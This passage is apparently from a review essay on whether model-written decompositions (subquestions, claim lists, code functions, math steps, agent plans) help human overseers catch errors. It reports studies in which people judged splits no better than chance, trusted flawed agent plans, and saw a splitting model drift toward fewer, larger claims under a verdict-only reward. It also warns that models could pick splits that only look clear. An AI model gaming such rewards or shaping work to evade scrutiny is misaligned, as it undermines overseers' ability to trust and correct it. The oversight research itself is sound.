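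The first version wrongly reported that 14 trials had no placebo. In 10 of these cases, the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in the other 4 it mentioned one without fully describing it. So the developers wrote a new split with two lines of questioning. One followed their own way of reading a trial report:

- What were the groups in the trial?
- What did each group receive?
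- Does any of this look like a placebo?
- If so, could participants tell which group they were in?

The other asked whether each paragraph showed that there was a placebo, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

The records showed that nearly all of this improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph questions. People who knew the task well had also written four sensible subquestions based on how they themselves would reason, but these contributed almost nothing because the model handled one of them badly. Whenever the subquestions led the model to find a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it reported that the matter was unclear. Final accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

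| Task | Items tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| What were the experiments? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the groups? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These figures measure improvements to a whole program, and only some of those improvements came from better subquestions. In the last four rows, the gains came from selecting paragraphs better and showing the model examples of good answers. On the question of how well groups kept to their treatment, better selection raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and the examples raised it to 70%. The developers also tried adding a step that discarded irrelevant paragraphs and, separately, a step that filled in missing context.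 With either one, accuracy fell back to 54%.

Some of the tasks were also easier than the starting scores suggest. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on whether there was a placebo, though only 10% on what it was. Information about how well a group had kept to the treatment was available for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, more than the first version did.

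Reppert and colleagues expect models to eventually take over most of this work, including designing the splits and diagnosing the errors. They themselves diagnosed errors by starting from answers they knew were wrong, so an overseer without the correct answers wouldn't know which records to open.

### Checking the subquestions themselves

A final answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about whether the subquestions were sufficient. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and others that models got around 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. The subquestions therefore have to be examined directly, which many researchers don't do. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to split research questions. Its prompt asked for two to five subquestions whose answers would together let a well-informed reader answer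 the original, which is almost the definition of an adequate decomposition, but its code checked only that the reply was a list of two to five pieces of text. Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini measured final answers, so their suspicion that the subtasks about deception were inadequate remains untested.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) compared model-written decompositions with reference decompositions for 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a collection of questions with two to four steps. A program counted how many of the reference steps appeared in the model's version, and how many of the links showing which steps depend on the answers to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of the steps and 89% of the links, GPT-5 recovered 93% and 81%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B recovered 69% and 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from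 2025, and newer models may do better.

Longer questions were harder. On questions with four steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 92% of the steps and 81% of the links, while Llama-3.1-70B recovered 59% and 34%. Models also lost more links when a question required combining two separate chains of subquestions, as in the theatre question, which ends by combining the date of Rossini's death with the date of the performance. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct steps and answers, most of the models linked them almost perfectly. So the main difficulty was writing the right subquestions, and some links were lost because the steps they connected were missing.

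A split can pass human review of its subquestions and still be inadequate. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) had annotators mark each model-written subquestion as valid if it contributed meaningfully to the main question and followed a logical path. The researchers discarded a split if any annotator judged fewer than 60% of its subquestions valid. A split with one bad subquestion out of three would pass. A split with three good subquestions that needed a fourth would also pass, because the annotators marked only the subquestions that were there.

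More researchers have checked how well models split existing text into separate claims, which is a common first step in automatic fact-checking. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were true to the answer, 397 made sense on their own, and the model missed 3 claims.

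Raters seem to agree less on which claims are missing than on the quality of the extracted ones. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators scored the quality of extracted claims and counted the ones the model had left out. Their scores had a correlation of 0.74 for quality but 0.58 for missing claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) instead measures completeness with a model that estimates the probability that the original text is true given all the extracted claims. This criterion is close to adequacy as defined for questions, but the accuracy of the score depends on the model.

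In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three co-authors rated the claims that four systems extracted from 25 answers, without knowing which system had produced them. One system, FActScore, scored high for completeness but close to zero for avoiding repetition. It achieved this coverage by producing overlapping and trivial claims, such as that a certain date is a date. Across the paper's fact-checking tests, FActScore averaged 23 claims per text and led to less accurate verdicts than the researchers' own system, which averaged 8.

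Splitting too little may be worse for an overseer. Another system, DyDecomp, extracted fewer than two claims per text on average. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it accepted 94% of the accurate answers but rejected only 8% of the inaccurate ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a large claim mixes true and false statements, so a search is less likely to find evidence against the false part. DyDecomp also used a different model to check the claims, which could explain some of the difference.

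Their training experiments show a risk of judging splits by final accuracy alone. When they rewarded the splitting model only for correct format and accurate verdicts, it learned to write fewer, larger claims. In the more successful version, the F1 score of the verdicts rose from 67 to 73 on material similar to the training data but fell from 69 to 65 on a different collection.

### Why the rates have no meaningful average

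| Study | What the model split | Model | Who judged | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Two-step questions | Specially trained model | Classifier | Subquestion is well-formed | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions with 2 to 4 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Program, using a reference split | Reference step is present | 96% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same questions | Llama-3.1-8B | The same program | Reference step is present | 69% |
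| Kim and colleagues | Book summaries | GPT-4 | Researchers | Claim matches the summary | 100 of 100 |
| *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* | Long answers | Language model | Two authors | Claim is true to the answer | 99.8% |
| *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* | The same answers | The same model | The same authors | Claim from the answer is present | About 99.3% |
| Magomere and colleagues | Sentences in long answers | FActScore (Llama-3.1-8B) | Three co-authors | Claims don't repeat each other | Near zero |

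None of these figures measures how often people judged a question's subquestions sufficient, which is what an overseer would most like to know. The high figures are for splitting existing text, which a checker can go through sentence by sentence, looking for each point among the claims. A question comes with no such text, so the checker must already know what matters, as with the boilers' fuel.

The share of steps that a model recovers also says little about the share of splits that are complete. On four-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 8.3% of the steps. If each question has four steps to recover, this is an average of

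$$4 \times 0.083 \approx 0.33$$

missing steps per question. The misses could be spread out, with a third of the splits each lacking one step, or concentrated, with 8% of the splits lacking all four. The share of complete splits could therefore be anything from 67% to 92%.

Reference splits are also a problem because a question can have more than one good split. The program that Liu and colleagues used matched subquestions by similarity of meaning, so it could reject a sensible alternative, or accept a subquestion that differed from the reference in one crucial word. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared only the number of subquestions with a reference number. Its system wrote that number for 46% of questions, one more for 39% and one fewer for 12%. The final answers had an F1 of 0.69 when there was one more subquestion than the reference number, 0.48 when the number matched and 0.41 when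 there was one fewer. *From Query to Logic* concludes that a redundant step does much less harm than a missing one. That may be true, but answers scored so much higher with one extra subquestion than with the matching number that the results also suggest the reference number was often too low, or that the system tended to write extra subquestions for easier questions.

The human raters in the table were researchers judging short texts they could read in full. A weaker overseer would probably miss more gaps.

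## Choosing the breakdown that helps people find errors

A decomposition can contain all the right parts and still be hard to check. One way to test this is to measure how well people work with it. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with computer programs. GPT-4 wrote a flawed program and then rewrote it as a set of named functions, one for each subtask, and people tried to repair it.

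Competitive programming consists of short, hard puzzles. An automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden test cases, so researchers can measure how good a program is at any point during its repair.

### Measuring how much a split helps

Assistive value combines the speed and completeness of people's repairs in one number. Let $q(t)$ be the share of hidden tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for $t$ minutes, and let $T$ be the length of the session. The assistive value of the split is the area under the curve of quality against time:

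$$\eta = \int_0^T q(t)\,dt$$

Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests, and two people each spend an hour working on it, using different splits. With split A, the first person reaches 70% after 10 minutes and 100% after 20. With split B, the second person makes no progress for half an hour, then reaches 80%, and gets to 100% after 50 minutes.

$$\eta_A = 0.4 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 10 + 1.0 \times 40 = 51$$

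$$\eta_B = 0.4 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 20 + 1.0 \times 10 = 38$$

Both people end up with a correct program, but split A scores much higher because the program was good for more of the hour.

Partial repairs also raise the score. If a third person reached 90% after 5 minutes but never found the last bug, that split would score $0.4 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 55 = 51.5$, slightly more than split A, even though the program is still wrong. Someone who needs a program that always works would prefer split A, so it helps that Wen and colleagues also report how many programs passed every test.

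### Critique, refine and rank

To collect examples of good and bad splits, the researchers first sampled five splits of each program from several models, had people repair the programs, and then asked them how the split had helped or hindered them. They looked for pairs of splits where one had a much higher assistive value and people praised it for the same aspects they had criticized in the other. They put only five such pairs into GPT-4's prompts as worked examples.

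For a new program, GPT-4 works through four steps:

1. It splits the program into functions, following a plain prompt.
2. It predicts what a person repairing this version would find unhelpful (critique).
3. It rewrites the split to deal with the criticism (refine).
4. It compares the rewritten versions in pairs and picks the one it expects to help people most (rank).

One of the worked examples is a puzzle about coin chests numbered from 1 to $n$. In each move, a player picks a number $x$ for which chest $2x+1$ exists, then takes a coin from each of chests $x$, $2x$ and $2x+1$ that still has one. The program must find the fewest moves that empty every chest. If $n$ is even, no move can reach the last chest, so the game never ends, and if $n$ is 1, there are no moves.

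The worse split of this program had separate functions for setting up the list of chests and for making a single move, and it handled the case $n=1$ inside the function that counts the moves. The critique was that setting up the list and making a move are not the main steps of the problem, and that the impossible cases should have their own function. In the better split, one short function checks for both impossible cases and another counts the moves. People could quickly see that the first function was correct, so the mistake had to be in the second. For example, with three chests holding 1, 2 and 3 coins, the program outputs 1, but the game takes 3 moves.

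The critique step seems worth having. When GPT-4 compared splits made with and without it, the ones made with it won 58.8% of the time and lost 35.3%. But GPT-4 was only predicting which splits would help people, and its predictions are often wrong.

A rewrite could also change what the program does. To prevent this, the researchers ran both versions on the test cases and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, they discarded the rewrite and had the model try again, up to eight times, before using the original program instead. GPT-4's splits from a plain prompt passed this check 98.8% of the time. A rewrite that passed could still behave differently from the original on an input that no test covers.

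The check also rejects a rewrite that fixes a bug the tests can detect, so any improvement in the experiment has to come from the person doing the repair. It would be useful outside the experiment too, since comparing two programs' outputs doesn't require knowing the correct ones. A tax opinion has no equally simple check, because nobody can run the original and the rewrite to see whether they mean the same thing.

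Asking GPT-4 to write the program in separate functions from the start would have been simpler, but the two versions would then have contained different mistakes. GPT-4 also did slightly worse that way. In one set of 120 problems, it fully solved 20 (16.7%), compared with 22 (18.3%) when it wrote normally.

### Thirty programs to repair

The 30 participants were Python programmers, mostly college students. Eleven counted as experts because they could solve hard problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and six of those had won medals in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. The researchers drew 30 problems at random from those where GPT-4's program had failed at least one test. Participants spent 177 hours on the study, and nobody repaired the same program twice.

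| Programs fully repaired | Original program | GPT-4's chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

According to the abstract, the method let non-experts solve "33.3% more problems", but that figure is a difference in percentage points. The percentages correspond to 9 and 19 programs out of 30, so non-experts repaired more than twice as many. Experts went from 17 to 27. With so few programs, the size of the gain is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval for non-experts is 10 to 57 percentage points.

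People also worked faster with the split. Non-experts' programs passed an average of 68% of the tests after 12 minutes instead of 40, and experts worked 2.4 times as fast.

Non-experts with the split repaired about as many programs as experts without it. Researchers hope for this result in sandwiching experiments, but Bowman and colleagues' participants, who could chat with a model, did not match experts.

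The improvement came mostly from the hard programs, and easy ones benefited very little. The researchers sorted programs into easy and hard by how long non-experts had taken to repair them. If those unassisted repairs also served as the baseline, some of the difference may be luck. A program would sometimes have been classed as hard because the person repairing it was slow, and the next person would probably have done better with or without a split.

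The time limit is also puzzling. Participants were told to stop once the program passed every hidden test or they had spent more than 30 minutes, but the paper reports repairs lasting over an hour. Perhaps people could continue if they wanted to. If so, the number of repaired programs partly reflects persistence, and a tidier program may have made people more willing to keep going.

Wen and colleagues describe several ways in which the splits helped. In one example, a program that decided the outcome of a game with piles had packed its special cases into a single long if-statement. The split gave two of them their own functions, one for piles of zero and one for equal piles, and people quickly realized that a third case was missing. The functions came from the original program, so they could not include a case it had left out. But naming the cases made the gap easier to notice, at least for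 people who understood the game and knew that something was wrong.

Another program, written for a puzzle about a set of doors, was split into one function that went through the doors and another that switched a single door. This split made it obvious that the program treated each door independently. In the puzzle, the doors affect each other, so people could find the mistake from the overall structure without reading the details.

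### Small pieces are not always useful pieces

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ways to split the code. In the first, a fixed rule moved every if-statement and loop into its own function, and GPT-4 then wrote the descriptions. In the second, GPT-4 split the code using a plain prompt. The researchers' method led to faster and better repairs than either.

Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of how complicated code is, counts the separate paths through it. Code with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each if-statement or loop adds at least 1. The table gives averages for the study's two problem collections, APPS and Code-Contests.

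| Version | Functions, APPS | Complexity, APPS | Functions, Code-Contests | Complexity, Code-Contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Rule-based split | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Plainly prompted split | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Split chosen with the examples | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The rule-based split produced the most and simplest pieces, but Wen and colleagues say it did not effectively help people in practice. A loop often implements only part of an idea, so a reader has to put several functions back together to see what the program is meant to do. OpenAI's algorithm for splitting books had a similar weakness because it divided the text by length and could separate a scene from the lines that explained it.

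This is a problem for anyone who wants to make checking easier by making each piece smaller, as Ought did when it proposed simpler steps to reduce its judges' mistakes. Steps in an argument differ from functions in a program, so simpler steps might still reduce mistakes in judging arguments, but simplicity alone is a poor guide to whether a split will help.

### Picking a split without using it

A separate test produced the finding most relevant to oversight. The researchers showed programmers two splits of the same program and asked which would lead to better repairs, without having them repair anything. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then checked the majority choices, and those of several automatic methods, against the assistive values from actual repairs.

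| Who or what chose | Picked the more useful split |
|---|---|
| People, by inspection | 49.5% |
| Lower cyclomatic complexity | 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 78.1% |

People did no better than a coin toss. Taking a majority vote should have helped them if they had any skill at this. If each person is right with probability $p$ and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of three is right with probability

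$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.6$, this is about 65%. A majority that is right half the time therefore suggests that the individuals were guessing too, or that they shared a preference for features that don't help.

The assistive values were probably noisy, since one person may repair a program faster than another for reasons unrelated to the split. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 predicted the same values correctly in more than three quarters of the pairs, so the code contained useful information that the people reading it didn't use.

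The gap between 49.5% and 78.1% somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and models, because GPT-4 had seen examples of which splits had worked and why, and the people had not. GPT-4 scored 66.7% without the examples, which is the fairer comparison. Nobody tested whether people would choose better after studying the same examples. They may well improve with experience, because participants who had just finished a repair rated the full method's splits as much more helpful than the simpler ones, which matches the measured results.

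This makes it risky to ask an overseer to approve a split by looking at it. Suppose a model offers two ways of breaking down a long audit and the overseer picks the one that looks clearer. On this evidence, that choice may not improve the chance of finding an error. Approving a single proposed split has the same weakness, because the overseer is still judging from its appearance how well it will work. It would be safer to have several people use each split on audits with known errors and keep the one that helps them most. That takes more work, but the results could guide many later audits.

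The finding is about how easy a split is to work with, not whether it is adequate. The consistency check was meant to ensure that both versions of a program did the same thing, so neither should have left out anything the other contained. People who can't tell which of two splits is easier to work with might still notice that a comparison of boilers leaves out fuel costs. Wen and colleagues did not ask anyone to look for such omissions.

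Letting a model choose the split would have worked better here, but it also lets the model decide how people see its work. GPT-4's examples came from actual repairs. A model that learned from first impressions instead could choose splits that only look clear, and training on human approval can make errors harder for people to see.

### The same test with plans

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the repair study. The closest later test used step-by-step plans for answering questions. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had four language models write two plans for each of 300 questions, either maths problems or trivia questions that required several facts. Participants saw both plans and chose the one they expected to help them more. They then followed one of the two, selected at random, and found the answer themselves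 with a calculator or a search engine.

The researchers considered a plan more helpful if people answered more accurately and quickly with it, after adjusting for each person's skill. They counted ties as half right.

| What predicted the more helpful plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

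With about 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is around 8 percentage points, so the participants' two scores are both consistent with guessing. Participants also could not choose well for themselves, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

These results support the finding that people choose poorly by inspection, but give much less support to the idea that models choose well. GPT-4o's lead over the participants is within the margin of error. Examples from earlier attempts might have helped GPT-4o, since they raised GPT-4's accuracy on programs by 11 points. Six reward models scored between 51% and 60%.

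Balepur and colleagues examined all 129 cases in which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had problems that nobody could have seen by reading them. For example, two plans were meant to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. One used a single search and the other used two smaller ones. People preferred the single search, but the search engine sent someone who tried it to an irrelevant page. Everyone who used the two smaller searches got the answer.

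People also went wrong with familiar methods. One problem asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each. The more popular plan worked with the totals for all the games and divided at the end. The other started with 23 points per game, subtracted 14 and divided by 3. Only 30% of the people who followed the popular plan were right at the first attempt, while everyone who followed the other plan was. Each plan had only about seven users on average, so the percentages for a single question are rough.

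Both basketball plans were correct. In a sample of 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans, by people and a GPT-4o agent, most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. An overseer who confirms that every step is correct would therefore miss a common reason a plan doesn't work.

### Noticing an error in the first place

Every program in the repair study was wrong, and participants knew they had to fix it. The interface also let them submit a repair and see how many hidden tests it passed. An overseer who receives a program from a model usually has neither advantage. The study therefore can't show how many faulty programs people would have accepted, or how many correct ones they would have rejected.

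Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. They also acknowledge that their participants were considerably more skilled than beginners, since the non-experts repaired 30% of the programs without help. Well-named functions would be of little help to someone who can't read code.

They did test whether splits helped models judge if a program was correct. With the splits, GPT-4 judged 42.9% of its own APPS programs correctly, up from 10.2% without them. On Code-Contests it reached 62.5%, up from 26.7%. Unaided scores so far below 50% suggest that most of these programs were wrong and that GPT-4 usually approved them. A judge that became more suspicious of every program would then also have improved, so the figures are weak evidence that the splits made errors easier to recognize.

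An older experiment measured whether people notice mistakes when nobody tells them there are any. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers to review changes to a small game program. Half received all the changes together, and half received them in two parts, which the researchers had separated by purpose. The developers who saw the split version reported fewer problems that weren't real, but they did not find more of the actual defects or understand the reasons for the changes any better.

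With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. The split was also much simpler than GPT-4's, and people had written the code. Still, the experiment's results suggest that a split could make repairs much faster without helping people notice that a repair is needed.

Xu and colleagues found a similar limit with another kind of help. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed people its two likeliest answers with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct, but did not raise it significantly where the model was wrong. People mostly benefited by accepting good suggestions. A review, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), calls the evidence on AI help for overseers mixed. One of its examples is CriticGPT, a model that criticizes answers. CriticGPT improved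 people's individual performance, but people and the model together did no better than the model alone.

Studies of tools for everyday work have mostly relied on what users say or whether they accept the result. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), participants rated code easier to verify when the tool divided the analysis into steps or phases than with an ordinary assistant. Smaller steps also helped them locate problems. But they checked the code mainly by reading it and using what they already knew, and they often had trouble when it used unfamiliar functions. Because they gave these ratings after using the tool, the ratings are more informative than first impressions, but people can find code easier to verify without checking it more accurately.

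At Bloomberg, a system called *Pomona* (2026) proposes small improvements to existing code and keeps each one short enough to review easily. Over three months, it sent 39 proposals to the first team that used it. The team accepted 32, including 28 that needed no further code changes, and four of the seven rejected proposals were accidental duplicates. Reviewers accepted 25 proposals without comment beyond the mandatory review. Most of these proposals may have been good, but reviewers who weren't looking closely would have left the same record. The only way to distinguish these explanations would be to count the bugs that turned up later.

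## People checking models' plans and reasoning steps

Models produce two other kinds of work that are already split into pieces: mathematics written as a series of steps, and agents' plans (an agent is a model that acts through software tools). In both cases, the model proposes the split and does most of the work, and people mark the steps or approve the plan.

### Marking mathematics line by line

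Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired labelers to mark solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A model built from GPT-4 wrote each solution with one step per line. The researchers used the marks to train a reward model that predicts whether each step is correct. Their training set has about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

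Labelers gave each step one of three labels:

- Positive, if it is correct, reasonable and makes progress.
- Neutral, if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress.
- Negative, in all other cases.

The paper's main text describes the neutral label a little differently, as a way to record ambiguity, for example when a step is technically valid but subtly misleading.

Labelers stopped marking a solution at the first negative step. In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they rated several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome and switched to having labelers mark complete solutions.

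A record that OpenAI published with the labels shows how the marking worked. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps of the model's solution restate the problem and suggest comparing prime factors, and the labeler marked both neutral. The third claims that

$$200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4,$$

which is false, because $2^5 \cdot 10^4$ is 320,000. The labeler marked it negative, rated four alternatives to it, and finished after 4 minutes and 38 seconds. Nobody marked the rest of the solution. Its last step correctly derives the answer 320,000 from the false factorization.

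Anyone could have rejected that answer at a glance, since a factor of 200,000 can't be larger than 200,000. But rejecting it would not have shown which step was wrong, and the reward model had to be trained on the location of the mistake.

### How accurate the labels are

Before working on complete solutions, each labeler marked 30 test questions. The researchers had already decided which steps could reasonably count as wrong, and OpenAI hired only the labelers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Each of the ten later rounds mixed another 10 to 20 such questions in with ordinary work. OpenAI used the results to remove labelers whose work got worse and to write guidance on common mistakes.

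A 75% pass mark admits people who disagree with the researchers about one time in four. Lightman and colleagues do not give an error rate for the finished labels, and nobody appears to have published an audit that does. Someone could at least measure how often the labelers agreed with each other, because OpenAI gave every labeler the same control questions and the published records identify those questions.

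An audit of the labels would have to account for the labelers' instructions. A good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, and labelers were told to mark a step negative if checking it required pencil and paper, on the grounds that the model had not explained it well enough. This rule is sensible for teaching a model to write for weaker overseers, but it means that some steps labeled negative are probably correct.

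The labelers also knew the correct final answer, which an overseer usually doesn't, though they did not see a reference solution. In the main phase, only 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, because the researchers selected wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. A labeler would soon have learned to expect a mistake, much like the programmers who repaired GPT-4's code. The labels are therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would have judged a mixture of right and wrong solutions without knowing the answers.

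The step labels were accurate enough to train a useful reward model. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78% of the 500 problems held back for testing. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a reward model trained on final answers alone. However, the two models had quite different training data. A fairer comparison between smaller models also favoured step labels, but those labels came from the large reward model rather than from people. A model can also learn well from labels with many random errors, so these results don't show how often the labelers were wrong.

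### Correct steps on the wrong route

The instructions sometimes call for labelers to approve every step so far in a solution that goes nowhere. A step counts as good if it is correct, fits the previous steps and is something a smart person might reasonably try, even if it turns out to be the wrong direction. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts, which it could not do if labelers penalized every unsuccessful idea.

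Incomplete solutions are harder to deal with. The instructions give this example for the equation $x^2+x=0$:

1. The equation is equivalent to $x(x+1)=0$. (Good)
2. If $x$ is not 0, we can divide by $x$ to get $x+1=0$. (Good)
3. The answer is $x=-1$. (Bad)

The first two steps are true. The solution fails because it never considers the case $x=0$, but labelers have no line to mark for a missing case. The instructions therefore have them treat the last line as a claim that the solution is complete and mark it negative if anything is missing.

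A labeler who knows that both 0 and −1 solve this equation will easily notice the gap. The instructions also include a version where the conclusion to prove is apparently that $x$ is an integer. The solution follows the same steps to −1, which is an integer, and stops there. The conclusion is true because 0 is an integer too, so knowing the right answer no longer helps. The labeler has to notice the missing case unaided, as somebody would with the boilers' fuel.

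A solution can also follow a good approach without ever reaching an answer. One way to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$ is to work out small powers of 2, whose last digits repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. The first few powers reveal the pattern, but after a while, working out another one correctly adds nothing. The instructions tell labelers to switch from rating these steps positive to rating them neutral somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$. In the early phase, when labelers approved one step at a time, solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made very slow progress.

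*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier researchers had not formally defined a correct step. It proposes calling a step correct if at least one correct solution contains it. The first two steps above meet this standard, because a solution could still go on to consider $x=0$. A person who approves a step under this definition is confirming only that the solution can still succeed.

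*AutoPRM* (2024) describes a rule that also covers dead ends. Annotators look for the first step that is wrong or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless someone revises it, and they count that step and every later one as incorrect. This requires knowing whether any correct solution could still follow. *AutoPRM*'s annotators had a standard solution to compare with, which an overseer checking new work would not have.

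### Approving or editing an agent's plan

Checking an agent's plan is closer to a weaker overseer's situation, because the user usually has no answer key. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people check such plans. The study recruited 347 crowd workers and analysed results from the 248 who remained after exclusions. Each did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan of numbered steps and then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could correct the actions, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

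The researchers chose tasks so that three of the model's own plans were good and three were flawed, and they did not plant any errors. In the first flawed plan, a single step covered two currency trades, so the agent made only one of them. The second left out a step to look up a credit card's full number from its last five digits. The third ended with a step that no available action could carry out.

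The table shows how many people trusted each plan when they could change nothing. It also compares their results with those of people who could edit the plan but not the actions.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Two actions in one step | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Missing step | 79% | 78% | 66% |
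| TV repair | Unusable extra step | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | None | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Return flights | None | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the good ones 87% of the time. Across all participants, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06.

He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust, which means trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one. They interpret this as showing that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But someone who trusted every plan would be calibrated on all the good ones and none of the flawed ones, so the correlation mostly reflects how readily people trusted plans of any quality.

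This trust was reasonable in a way. The plan for the credit card payment lacked a step, but it still led to the correct result in 78% of cases without any help. The currency plan was flawed only because the experiment allowed one action per step. The tutorial explained this rule, but a normal reader would see both trades in the plan and have no reason to object.

### What people's edits did

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but few fixed the currency plan. Only about 14 got both trades through, including those who could also correct the actions. The plan's average quality on the researchers' five-point scale rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, which is also consistent with about one person in eight repairing it completely and the rest not improving it. The edits did not raise the average quality of the other two flawed plans, and they made the TV repair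 plan slightly worse.

Edits also damaged good plans. Average quality fell for all three of them, and it fell most for the alarm plan. Among people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions, its quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and correct results fell from 95% to 75%. A damaged plan lost between one and four points, so between 18% and 70% of these people must have made it worse. The fall in correct results suggests that the true share was nearer 18%. He and colleagues excluded four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm in ordinary use might be a little greater.

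Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, and they could have caused part of the damage by deleting details the agent needed. Others hardly checked the plans. One said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Correcting the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else, though most still ended up with the wrong trip. With the currency trades, correcting actions helped only people who could also edit the plan, because anyone else who noticed that the second trade was missing had no later step in which to add it.

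Over all six tasks, people who could edit the plan and correct the actions got 56% of the results right, while the agent alone got 54%. This difference was not statistically significant, and the extra involvement raised people's workload and made them less confident. The participants also failed to tell good plans from flawed ones. A newer model than GPT-3.5-turbo would make fewer mistakes, but it would not necessarily make flawed plans easier to recognize.

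### When to ask for a check

The agent can also pause for approval while it works. If it makes a mistake at step 5 of a 30-step task, a user who checks only at the end has to redo 26 steps, while one who checks after every ten steps has to redo six. Checking every step minimizes rework but requires the most attention.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that picks when users should check an agent's work to minimize the expected total time. The model is based on a pattern they observed in eight people using existing agents, in which the user checks the result, looks back through the steps for the error, corrects it and has the agent redo the rest. In a second study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster with the scheduled checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

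The schedule can save this time only if people recognize an error when the agent pauses. People can look at each action and still let a wrong one through, as happened with the itineraries for Japan.

### Reading the record of a finished run

An agent that searches the web for ten minutes leaves a long record of its actions, explanations and screenshots, called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent used a system called Magentic-UI to plan and do the work.

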